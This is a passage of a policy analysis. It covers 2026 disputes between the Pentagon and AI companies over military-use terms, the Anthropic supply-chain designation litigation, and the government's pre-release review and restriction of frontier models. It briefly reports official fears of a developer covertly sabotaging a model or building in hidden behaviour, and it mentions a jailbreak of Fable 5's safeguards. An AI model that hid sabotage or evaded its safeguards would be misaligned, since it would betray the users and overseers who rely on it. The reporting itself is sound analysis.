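- Anthropic's terms would forbid it. Profiling 5,000 Americans is mass surveillance in any ordinary sense, and it wouldn't matter whether the purchase was legal. If the office wanted only 20 profiles, it could argue that this wasn't "mass".
- OpenAI's February text would probably allow it. The office would say that data on open sale isn't "private information" and that its approval procedure makes the monitoring constrained. It would have to be careful with the Privacy Act, though. If it relied on the law enforcement exception, it would run into OpenAI's limit on domestic law enforcement.
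- OpenAI's March text would probably forbid it. The data is commercial, the targets are Americans and nobody profiles 5,000 people by accident. The office could reply that it was assessing threats and not conducting surveillance. It would have a better case if it had asked the model to look for foreign agents in the crowd, because it could then call the profiles of Americans incidental.
- Google's terms would probably allow it in practice. The office could have an analyst check each profile and call that "appropriate human oversight". If Google disagreed, it would have no veto over a lawful operational decision.
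- xAI's terms, as far as they are public, would allow it if it was lawful.

If OpenAI found out and objected, it's unclear who would settle the dispute. Under ordinary procurement rules, a government official makes the first decision on a contractor's claim, and the contractor must usually keep working in the meantime. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* explains that a supplier that stopped work would probably be in breach itself. OpenAI's prototype agreement is outside those rules, so the company may have negotiated a better right to leave, but it hasn't published one. Altman reportedly told OpenAI's staff in March that Hegseth would have the final say over how the Pentagon uses the models.

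### The argument for leaving it to the government

The Pentagon's main argument is that the president and Congress, whom voters choose and can remove, should decide how the armed forces use a model. If a supplier forbids a use that the law allows, a few unelected executives such as Amodei or Altman have overruled an elected government. Commanders also can't plan a war around the moral views of eight companies. Many people would like to limit the two uses that Anthropic excluded, but another chief executive could use the same power over military use to rule out helping to defend Taiwan, or could forbid a use to protect the company's business in a hostile country.

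The small number of suppliers makes this argument stronger. A government that dislikes one truck maker's terms can buy from another. If every frontier AI company adopted the same exclusion, the Pentagon would have no alternative, and the exclusion would have much the same effect as a law, though no legislature had passed it.

Company leaders largely accept that the government should make these decisions. Altman wrote that "it should be the government making the key decisions about society", as Capacity reported. Amodei has said that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. His defence is that Anthropic never objected to a particular operation. It stated in advance two purposes for which it would not sell, and the Pentagon was free to buy elsewhere. That is a good answer as long as the Pentagon has other suppliers, as it did then.

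The argument that elected officials, not companies, should decide how the military uses a model is weakest for purchased data. Congress never voted to let the Pentagon use it to profile Americans. It passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986, before smartphones existed. Here "lawful" means only that Congress didn't foresee the practice, so a company that refuses to help isn't overruling a decision by elected representatives.

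### The argument against trusting the executive's reading

The critics mainly object that the executive interprets the law for itself, often in secret. The civil liberties groups' brief gives several examples. A law passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001 let the government demand business records "relevant" to certain investigations. Officials secretly read "relevant" as covering the records of nearly every phone call in the United States, and collected them for most of a decade. Justice Department lawyers also secretly approved warrantless wiretapping by the NSA and torture by the CIA. The executive considered all these programmes lawful at the time, so an "all lawful purposes" clause would not have stopped an agency from using a model to help with them.

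Courts can rarely correct such readings. A person who sues over surveillance has to show that the government watched them, and the surveillance is usually secret. If they manage that, the government can ask the judge to dismiss the case on the grounds that it would expose state secrets. The problem is simpler for autonomous weapons, because the Pentagon both writes and interprets Directive 3000.09, which governs them.

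The law still has value. Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records in 2015, and clear statutory language is harder to reinterpret than the word "relevant". But Congress acted only after Edward Snowden leaked the programme's existence in 2013.

A company's contractual exclusion has some of the same weaknesses. The Pentagon would still be the first to interpret "mass surveillance", and a supplier that can't see how people use its model may never learn of a violation. But an exclusion gives the supplier, which is outside the executive, a right to disagree, and it can go to court or decline to renew the contract. An "all lawful purposes" clause gives the supplier no such right over a use that the executive considers lawful.

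Congress could settle the matter with more legitimacy than either the Pentagon or a company has, but Axios found in April 2026 that it was far from doing so. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wanted a "five-second rule" for AI weapons, because a person with less than five seconds to decide may simply approve whatever the machine proposes. In June, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). In July, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported the panel's approval. That approval doesn't bind the Pentagon, but because nearly all the contracts allow any lawful use, a new statute would tighten all of those at once, without renegotiation.

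## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic was the only one of the four companies to refuse the "any lawful use" wording outright. Within a week of Anthropic's refusal in February 2026, the Trump administration had told every federal agency to stop using Claude and military contractors to stop doing any business with the company. It had also used two statutes to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a legal finding that a supplier endangers national security systems. Two federal courts have since issued conflicting rulings on these measures.

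### Negotiations in private and in public

Dario Amodei and the Pentagon's Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. In its August order, the most detailed account of the dispute, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the private talks stayed respectful. On 15 January Amodei sent a long explanation of why Anthropic excluded two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. He wrote that the exclusions came from the company's knowledge of how its models behave and fail, and that Anthropic was "not second-guessing" the military's expertise.

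According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the exclusions. Michael later described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain" in the memo that justified the designation. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond its usage policy. Anthropic probably thought it was being flexible, but an officer who had to call a company for permission during an operation would understandably see this as a veto.

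The two sides also argued in public. In January Amodei published an essay calling for "bright red lines" against democracies abusing AI, and on 12 February he gave The New York Times an interview on the same subject. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". The public argument later mattered in court, because the Constitution gives the government much less freedom to punish a company for its opinions than to reject the company's contract terms.

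### Two threats in one meeting

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy. According to Heck, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He said nothing about the models being unsafe or open to tampering. But he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses", and described two actions the Pentagon might take if the company refused.

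One option was to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency. The other was to force Anthropic to supply Claude without its restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies prioritize orders for national defence.

Compelling Anthropic to accept the Pentagon's terms might have been easier than it sounds. The Pentagon already had working copies of Claude, and the two exclusions were contract terms, so an order cancelling them would have removed the main obstacle. An order to train a new model to the government's specification would have been much harder to justify, because it would have required the company to make something it had never sold. The administration never invoked the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided how far the Act reaches.

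Judge Lin thought the threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other treated it as a danger to national security. A government can need a product and also distrust its maker, but if the Pentagon really feared that Anthropic would sabotage a future model, it would have been strange to force the company to build that model against its will.

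Amodei refused on 26 February, stating publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

### The orders of 27 February

President Trump responded on Truth Social at 3:47 p.m. the next day, over an hour before the deadline. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and directed every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and agencies in a similar position six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted two orders on X, directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and declaring that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

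The ban on commercial activity extended far beyond military work. Read literally, it would have barred a firm that sold boots to the Army from using Claude for its payroll, and it would have barred Amazon, which sells cloud services to the Pentagon, from continuing to host Claude for anyone.

Civilian agencies began to comply the same day. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, the GSA suspended Anthropic's models on the AI platform it runs for other agencies, and State Department staff received instructions to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security followed within days. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which has no military role, also announced that it was dropping Anthropic.

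The Pentagon produced its written justification after Hegseth's post. Michael's four-page memo is dated Monday 2 March, one business day later, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the letter notifying it of its designation the same day. The 180-day removal order followed on 5 March and also required the Pentagon's components to write the prohibition into current and future contracts with defence suppliers.

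### Two statutes

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. A company excluded under the newer statute has 60 days to petition the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Congress gave that court sole responsibility for such cases. Anthropic could challenge everything else, including the orders posted on social media, in an ordinary trial court.

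| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, "maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, "maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
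| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Judge Lin set the designation aside on 27 August 2026 | The court upheld the exclusion 2 to 1 on 25 September 2026 |

The designation under section 3252 was much narrower than Hegseth's post. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, Justice Department lawyers told the California court that military contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers. The lawyers said contractors could even use it, under a general licence, to write software for a Pentagon national security system, unless the Pentagon separately told them not to. That is hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage, since a sabotaged model could put harmful code into such a system.

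### Judge Lin: an unlawful punishment

Judge Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March. In that ruling, Lin rejected the "Orwellian notion" of branding an American company a potential adversary, according to SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic’s bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026). The final ruling, on 27 August, favored Anthropic on nearly every claim.

On free speech, the government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Judge Lin did not believe this. Anthropic's exclusions had been in its terms for two years, during which the Pentagon gave it a Top Secret clearance and a contract, and the record contained no supply chain concern until the dispute became public. The best evidence against the government's claim is Michael's memo, in which he cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as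 one reason the risk had grown.

Another of Judge Lin's arguments is less convincing. Government lawyers wrote that, whatever the contract said, Anthropic might secretly alter a future model to suit its moral views. Judge Lin took this to concede that Anthropic could not have saved itself by accepting the Pentagon's terms on 27 February. But accepting those terms would have given the Pentagon less reason to distrust Anthropic, so the government didn't really concede that.

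Judge Lin also found that the Pentagon had denied Anthropic due process, the constitutional right to notice and a chance to respond before the government takes something away. Michael mistakenly believed that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation, and Anthropic could have corrected him within a day if anyone had asked. For the legal rule, Judge Lin relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier, which found that the Pentagon should have given Hesai notice and a chance to respond before labelling it a "Chinese military company".

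Section 3252 itself was the third problem. Judge Lin read it as covering covert acts such as planting malicious code, while Anthropic had stated its terms openly. The Pentagon had also skipped safeguards that Congress and its own regulations required:

- Hegseth had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work. He sent six identical letters to congressional committees, and none discussed any alternative.
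- The under secretary for intelligence was supposed to assess the risk. The Pentagon used an assessment by Michael, who was negotiating against Anthropic at the time.

The government's explanation also changed during the case. On 17 March, Michael said in a declaration that it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he dropped this claim and discussed only the risk from new versions. Judge Lin concluded that the stated reasons were probably a pretext.

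Judge Lin found that Anthropic had not proved its claim that Trump had no power to order every agency to stop using its products. Her ruling stops the agencies from carrying out the order because the order was retaliation, which leaves open whether a president could give a similar order for a better reason. The Pentagon can still end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means and buy from someone else.

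### The D.C. Circuit: no bad motive needed

In April, the D.C. Circuit had indicated how it might rule by refusing to suspend the exclusion while the case was pending. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military supply during a war.

In September, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao formed the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The main question was what "manipulate" means. Anthropic argued that Congress had hostile states and other bad actors in mind. The majority defined "manipulate" as "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" as "to decline to grant or allow", according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands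 the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court. Neither definition involves a bad motive. The majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but thought them irrelevant, because the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Anthropic pointed out that it can't access a deployed model. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's reply that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon can't rely on AI "trapped in amber". This is the strongest part of the opinion, because a model that is never replaced soon becomes outdated, and the military has to trust the developer again with every update.

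Judge Henderson thought the surrounding words, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", showed that Congress meant "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". In her view, the statute does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

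The statute's text partly supports each side. Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 where the older law has "an adversary", and it attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs. But the majority's definitions seem too broad. Every software company skilfully arranges how its product works, and nearly every licence declines to allow something. If that is enough, almost any supplier could qualify, and the main remaining protection would be the defence secretary's own judgment of who is dangerous. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

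### Where the statutes don't explain the disagreement

The majority had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower section 3252. The difference in statutory wording therefore explains why the courts reached opposite results on that point, but not why they disagreed about the Constitution.

On speech, the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing "a contract term that the Department deemed essential", not for its views on AI regulation. Judge Lin also considered Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial activity, both of which contained insults. But in both cases the main basis for the designation was Michael's memo, with its complaint about the press. Hegseth had demanded the same contract wording from every AI supplier since January, so the Pentagon would probably have stopped buying even from a company that refused quietly. It is much less clear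 that the Pentagon would also have called that company a national security risk, and the evidence on this point better supports Judge Lin.

The majority held that any error in failing to give Anthropic notice was harmless. It reasoned that an earlier hearing would have made no difference, because the Pentagon sent its supporting documents on 19 March, Anthropic replied, and Hegseth still refused to reconsider on 3 June. That may well be true, given that Hegseth had announced in February that "This decision is final." But the same reasoning would excuse any official who has already made up their mind from giving notice. The majority also held that urgency justified hearing Anthropic only after the decision. Judge Lin had found no urgency, because the Pentagon decides when to install a new version of Claude.

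On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary and CIA director, and a group of former national security officials backed the request, according to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would agree to rehear the case. Morse cites three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive, but three cases are weak evidence for a forecast. The petition still appears to be pending in early December.

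### The government's case and the replies

Some of the government's concerns would be reasonable under any administration. The Pentagon depended on a single supplier, Anthropic, for classified work, and Anthropic had already ruled out two uses and might rule out more. Officers making plans that relied on Claude could not know what Anthropic would object to next year. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer, told the D.C. Circuit there was a "very real prospect of new red lines".

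The Pentagon also can't inspect an AI model the way it inspects a truck. Government lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that ordinary evaluation doesn't work, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). At the May hearing, Judge Rao likewise called Claude a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. When testing can't rule out hidden behaviour, the buyer has to rely on trust. By March the Pentagon no longer trusted Anthropic, partly because an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

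Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Judge Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects to a vendor keeping control over lawful military uses of a system that missions depend on.

The record contains replies to most of these arguments. Dependence on one supplier is a reason to add others, and Amodei had offered to help with the transition. The government conceded that opacity is a problem with every frontier model. The Pentagon had also begun auditing its existing Anthropic technology for malicious changes but did not tell the court it had found any. Meanwhile, officials kept discussing cooperation on Mythos with Anthropic, which is hard to explain if they suspected sabotage.

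The argument about trust is harder to dismiss. A company that thinks some lawful military uses are wrong has a motive to train its next model against them. But Anthropic had put its objections in writing and in the newspapers, which is some evidence that it was not planning secret sabotage. The Pentagon could reasonably decide not to build its most important systems on Claude. None of its arguments justifies removing Claude from a housing agency or forbidding a bootmaker to buy it. *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic*, in the conservative magazine National Review, called the label "plain old bullying".

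### What the executive can still do to a supplier

The two rulings leave the government with several ways to put pressure on a company that sets limits.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Refusing to buy, or lawfully ending a contract | Available; Anthropic does not dispute it |
| Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain under section 4713 | Upheld 2 to 1; rehearing request pending |
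| Designation under section 3252 | Set aside by Judge Lin; further appeals possible |
| President's order to all agencies to stop using a product | Agencies may not carry out this one; the president's general power is unsettled |
| Ban on contractors' private dealings with the company | Unlawful; the government conceded that no statute allows it |
| Compulsion under the Defense Production Act | Threatened, never used, untested in court |

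The exclusion is the most important measure for now because it applies to contractors' work for the Pentagon as well as to the Pentagon itself. Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon as a direct customer, but it expected the measures together to eliminate 50 to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and to reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers had contacted the company, worried about being associated with it. Anthropic, the plaintiff, supplied these figures, and the government responded that the company had kept growing. Judge Lin gave the growth little weight because it came after the March injunction.

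Fear can have some of the same effects as the ban that the government could not defend. In Industry Trade Associations' *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), technology trade groups complained of the compliance burden on companies outside the dispute. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor with one Pentagon project and fifty private customers may find it cheaper to drop Claude everywhere than to prove that nobody used it on the Pentagon project. Judge Lin noted that the Pentagon could also enforce a boycott by quietly passing over companies that ignored it, since it has wide discretion over which contractors it hires.

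### What other suppliers can infer

The Pentagon began to treat Anthropic's exclusions as a security threat only after changing its own policy, so a supplier can't count on terms even if the Pentagon has accepted them for years.

The majority's definition matters particularly to OpenAI, because the control it says it has over its classifiers would give it more technical power to "deny" a function than Anthropic had. If OpenAI blocked a use that the Pentagon considered lawful, a defence secretary could use the September ruling against it almost unchanged. Google is at less risk because it gave up any veto over lawful operations.

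The rulings also give companies an odd incentive to criticise the government publicly. If the government then punishes them, they can argue retaliation, as Anthropic did successfully in California. A company that refuses quietly has much less to base that argument on. Officials, meanwhile, have a reason to say less. If Hegseth had posted nothing and had excluded Anthropic with a dry memo about one contract term, Judge Lin would have had far less evidence of retaliation.

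The dispute probably wasn't what made the other companies accept the Pentagon's wording, at least at first. xAI accepted it in February, and OpenAI reached its agreement on the day of Trump's order, before the formal designation. Google signed in late April, after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, but it also wanted the business and had dropped its own ban on weapons work a year earlier. The dispute's effect will be clearer when one of these companies wants to enforce a limit it has already negotiated. It will have to weigh that limit against its sales to every customer that also works for the Pentagon, unless its model is so much better than its competitors' that the government can't do without it.

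## Government access to models before release, and control over release

US agencies can also use some models before anyone can buy them. The oldest form of early access is voluntary safety testing, which Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to in August 2024. In 2026 the government began to influence when companies release finished models and who gets them first.

### CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute

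The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models by agreement with their developers. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had renegotiated its 2024 agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on leading models that were still unreleased, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by its parent agency, NIST.

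Developers often give CAISI versions with weakened safeguards or none. A tester who wants to know whether a model can write malware learns little when the model refuses, because someone may later find a way around the refusal. As a result, some government staff work with more permissive versions than the public can buy. Staff from other agencies can join the tests, and the agreements also cover testing in classified environments. NIST doesn't identify the agencies or explain what their staff may do with what they learn, such as whether an intelligence officer who sees a model find a flaw in a foreign-made router may use that knowledge after the test.

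Outsiders used to learn something from CAISI's published reviews. According to Gizmodo, The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2026 that officials had told CAISI to pause the reviews while the government carried out a new executive order.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has had similar access. It was among the testers who spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Claude Fable 5's safeguards before launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The institute depends on companies' willingness to give it access and, lately, also on the US government. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether any foreign government would count as a "trusted partner" under the new American rules. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) also asks whether those rules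 stop companies from sharing models with other governments.

### How Executive Order 14409 works

Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Mythos, its model with strong cyber capabilities, led to the order. Within weeks, White House officials were briefing Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on plans for a formal process. Some officials wanted the government to get new models first, but without the power to block their release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

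President Trump nearly dropped the plan for voluntary government review of models before release. On 21 May, he called off the signing ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some company executives were already flying to Washington, according to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had phoned that morning, reportedly to warn that voluntary review could become a licensing system. The draft gave the government 90 days with a model, but the version Trump signed on 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), allows up to 30.

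As the first step, the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks, had 60 days to develop "a classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order mentions only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify. Developers see the assessments only "as appropriate".

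The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director (a White House official), the president's science adviser, CISA's director and others from the Pentagon. The order doesn't make clear whether "such a determination" means the choice of threshold or the verdict on each model. Tech Policy Press takes it to cover each model. Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm, notes that the decision belongs to an intelligence agency and not to a civilian body such as NIST. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, is consulted only on the design of the process and has no named part in the determination.

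A developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". Under the order, public release comes after both, although many news reports describe the 30 days as the period before public release. The order doesn't limit how long partners can have the model before the public does, so the public could wait much longer than 30 days.

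The company and the government choose the partners together. The order gives two purposes for the partners' early access, to "promote secure innovation" and to make critical infrastructure safer from hackers, but it gives no criteria for choosing partners. Another section mentions that agencies might help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models.

Under Trump's order, nothing in this process authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security argued that a president needs a statute to create such a requirement, and that the order cites none. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, objected that the "covered" label isn't voluntary. The NSA can apply it on the basis of a test that the model's developer can't see or contest, and the developer chooses only whether to hand over access,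 according to Breaking Defense. The NSA can do this mainly with models already on sale, which it can test like any other customer. It can't easily test an unreleased model unless the developer cooperates.

### The unpublished framework

Most of the practical terms are in a separate framework that the agencies had to design by 1 August. On 3 August a White House official announced it was complete but refused to describe it. The order doesn't classify the framework, but the official told reporters that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft.

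The next day officials went through it with invited companies, including Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, as Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported. Some of the contents leaked to Axios' *Scoop* (2026):

- The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly.
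- It excludes open models and is not to restrict them once developers have released them.
- During the 30 days, the models stay in high-security environments, few employees can use them, and detailed logs record who does.
- Officials from several agencies take part in the review.

Companies also heard that they should submit versions close to the one they plan to release, not early ones.

The review excludes open models, which leaves a large gap. A developer can publish the weights of a model that is very good at hacking without going through the review, and nobody can recall the weights afterwards. Officials told companies at the same meeting that they were considering extending the review to open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. Even that wouldn't reach foreign developers who don't want to cooperate. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution noted in Axios' *What Trump's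 AI framework means for China* that many of the best open models are Chinese.

Both supporters and opponents of stricter AI regulation criticised the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter federal rules, wrote that "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work" (Fortune, 2026). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who favours light regulation, called the process a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Semafor reported concern in the industry that companies outside the meeting might not volunteer for a review they knew nothing about. The secrecy may also help the largest companies, because they have read the rules. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

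Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September. According to its *Complaint* (2026), the group wanted only unclassified material, such as the terms of participation, the participants' names and the legal authority for the programme. The administration then declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with the group, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

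On 30 October the government replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. They include a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). One of the three exemptions officials cited for that document covers classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the August remark unless part of the document was already classified at the time or was classified later. Another protects the government's internal deliberations, which is a poor fit for a document that officials had gone over with the industry.

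The public doesn't know which companies take part either. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name any participants (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

### Mythos, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

Three restricted releases in 2026 came before the framework was ready, so they are better evidence than the order's text of how much influence the government has in practice.

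| Model | Who restricted it | When | Who could use it meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos | Anthropic | From April 2026 | About 40 organisations; reportedly also the NSA |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The Commerce Department | 12 June to 1 July 2026 | At first no customers; later selected "trusted partners", for Mythos 5 only |
| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the White House's request | 26 June to 9 July 2026 | About 20 organisations |

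Anthropic chose on its own initiative to limit Mythos to about 40 organisations, because it thought the model would be too useful to attackers and wanted those organisations to find and repair flaws first. By May the NSA was reportedly using it too, despite the Pentagon's supply chain risk designation. The government seems to have made an exception because Mythos was so capable. The reports don't establish whether the NSA used it to protect American systems, to find ways into foreign ones or only to test it.

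Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed in June. Fable 5 is the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5 (Brennan Center, 2026). At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic presumably had no quick way to check the nationality of hundreds of millions of users, so it turned both models off for everyone. According to Protect Democracy, the shutdown took ninety minutes, and the government had never before used this export-control authority to restrict access to an AI model.

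The directive gave no details of the government's concern. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic received only verbal evidence, which described asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said the technique had found a few minor, known flaws that other companies' public models could also find. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that the tip had apparently come from Amazon, and called the decision "entirely arbitrary".

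Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and the government may have had evidence that it didn't share. But Anthropic argued that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to some narrow jailbreak, so the same standard would halt nearly all new releases. If that is right, officials applied a rule to one company that they couldn't have applied to all. They were also fighting that company in court, which makes their motive hard to judge. The US government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, so early access did not prevent a recall.

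The legal basis also looks weak. US export rules can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the country. But a customer who uses a model over the internet receives only its answers, not its weights. An essay in the Harvard Law Review points out that the Commerce Department doesn't regard potential access to answers that don't exist yet as a release. The department could in principle have put the models themselves on its control list, but the category for model weights was to come from a Biden-era rule that the Trump administration rescinded in May 2025. Outsiders cannot settle the question because the government has not published the directive, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes.

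Access to Mythos 5 returned first, for a group of "trusted partners" chosen by government agencies. Their names and the reasons for choosing them are still secret. The Commerce Department lifted all the controls on 30 June, after working with Anthropic on the models' security, and the public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Anthropic never challenged the directive in court.

Before the Anthropic episode had ended, the White House offices of the National Cyber Director and the science adviser asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, the administration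 believed that a staggered release would let US intelligence agencies identify threats before hostile governments and criminals had the model.

OpenAI had planned an open launch, but on 26 June it gave GPT-5.6 to about 20 organisations that the government had approved, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) more mildly calls them partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". TechSpot, citing The Information, reported that the administration approved customers case by case. OpenAI also wrote that this kind of process shouldn't become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and others. OpenAI assessed the model as below its "Critical" threshold for cyber risk and said the model had not managed to build a complete working attack on the Chromium or Firefox browsers by itself.

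The government cleared a broad launch on 8 July, and OpenAI released the model the next day. OpenAI could in theory have refused the government's request, but the request came less than two weeks after the Commerce Department had taken a competitor's best models off the market. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that every developer now has to read such requests as an implicit threat. That fairly describes the companies' incentives, even though the order disclaims any licensing requirement. Google gave the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model in July, apparently without public dispute.

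### The request about cryptography

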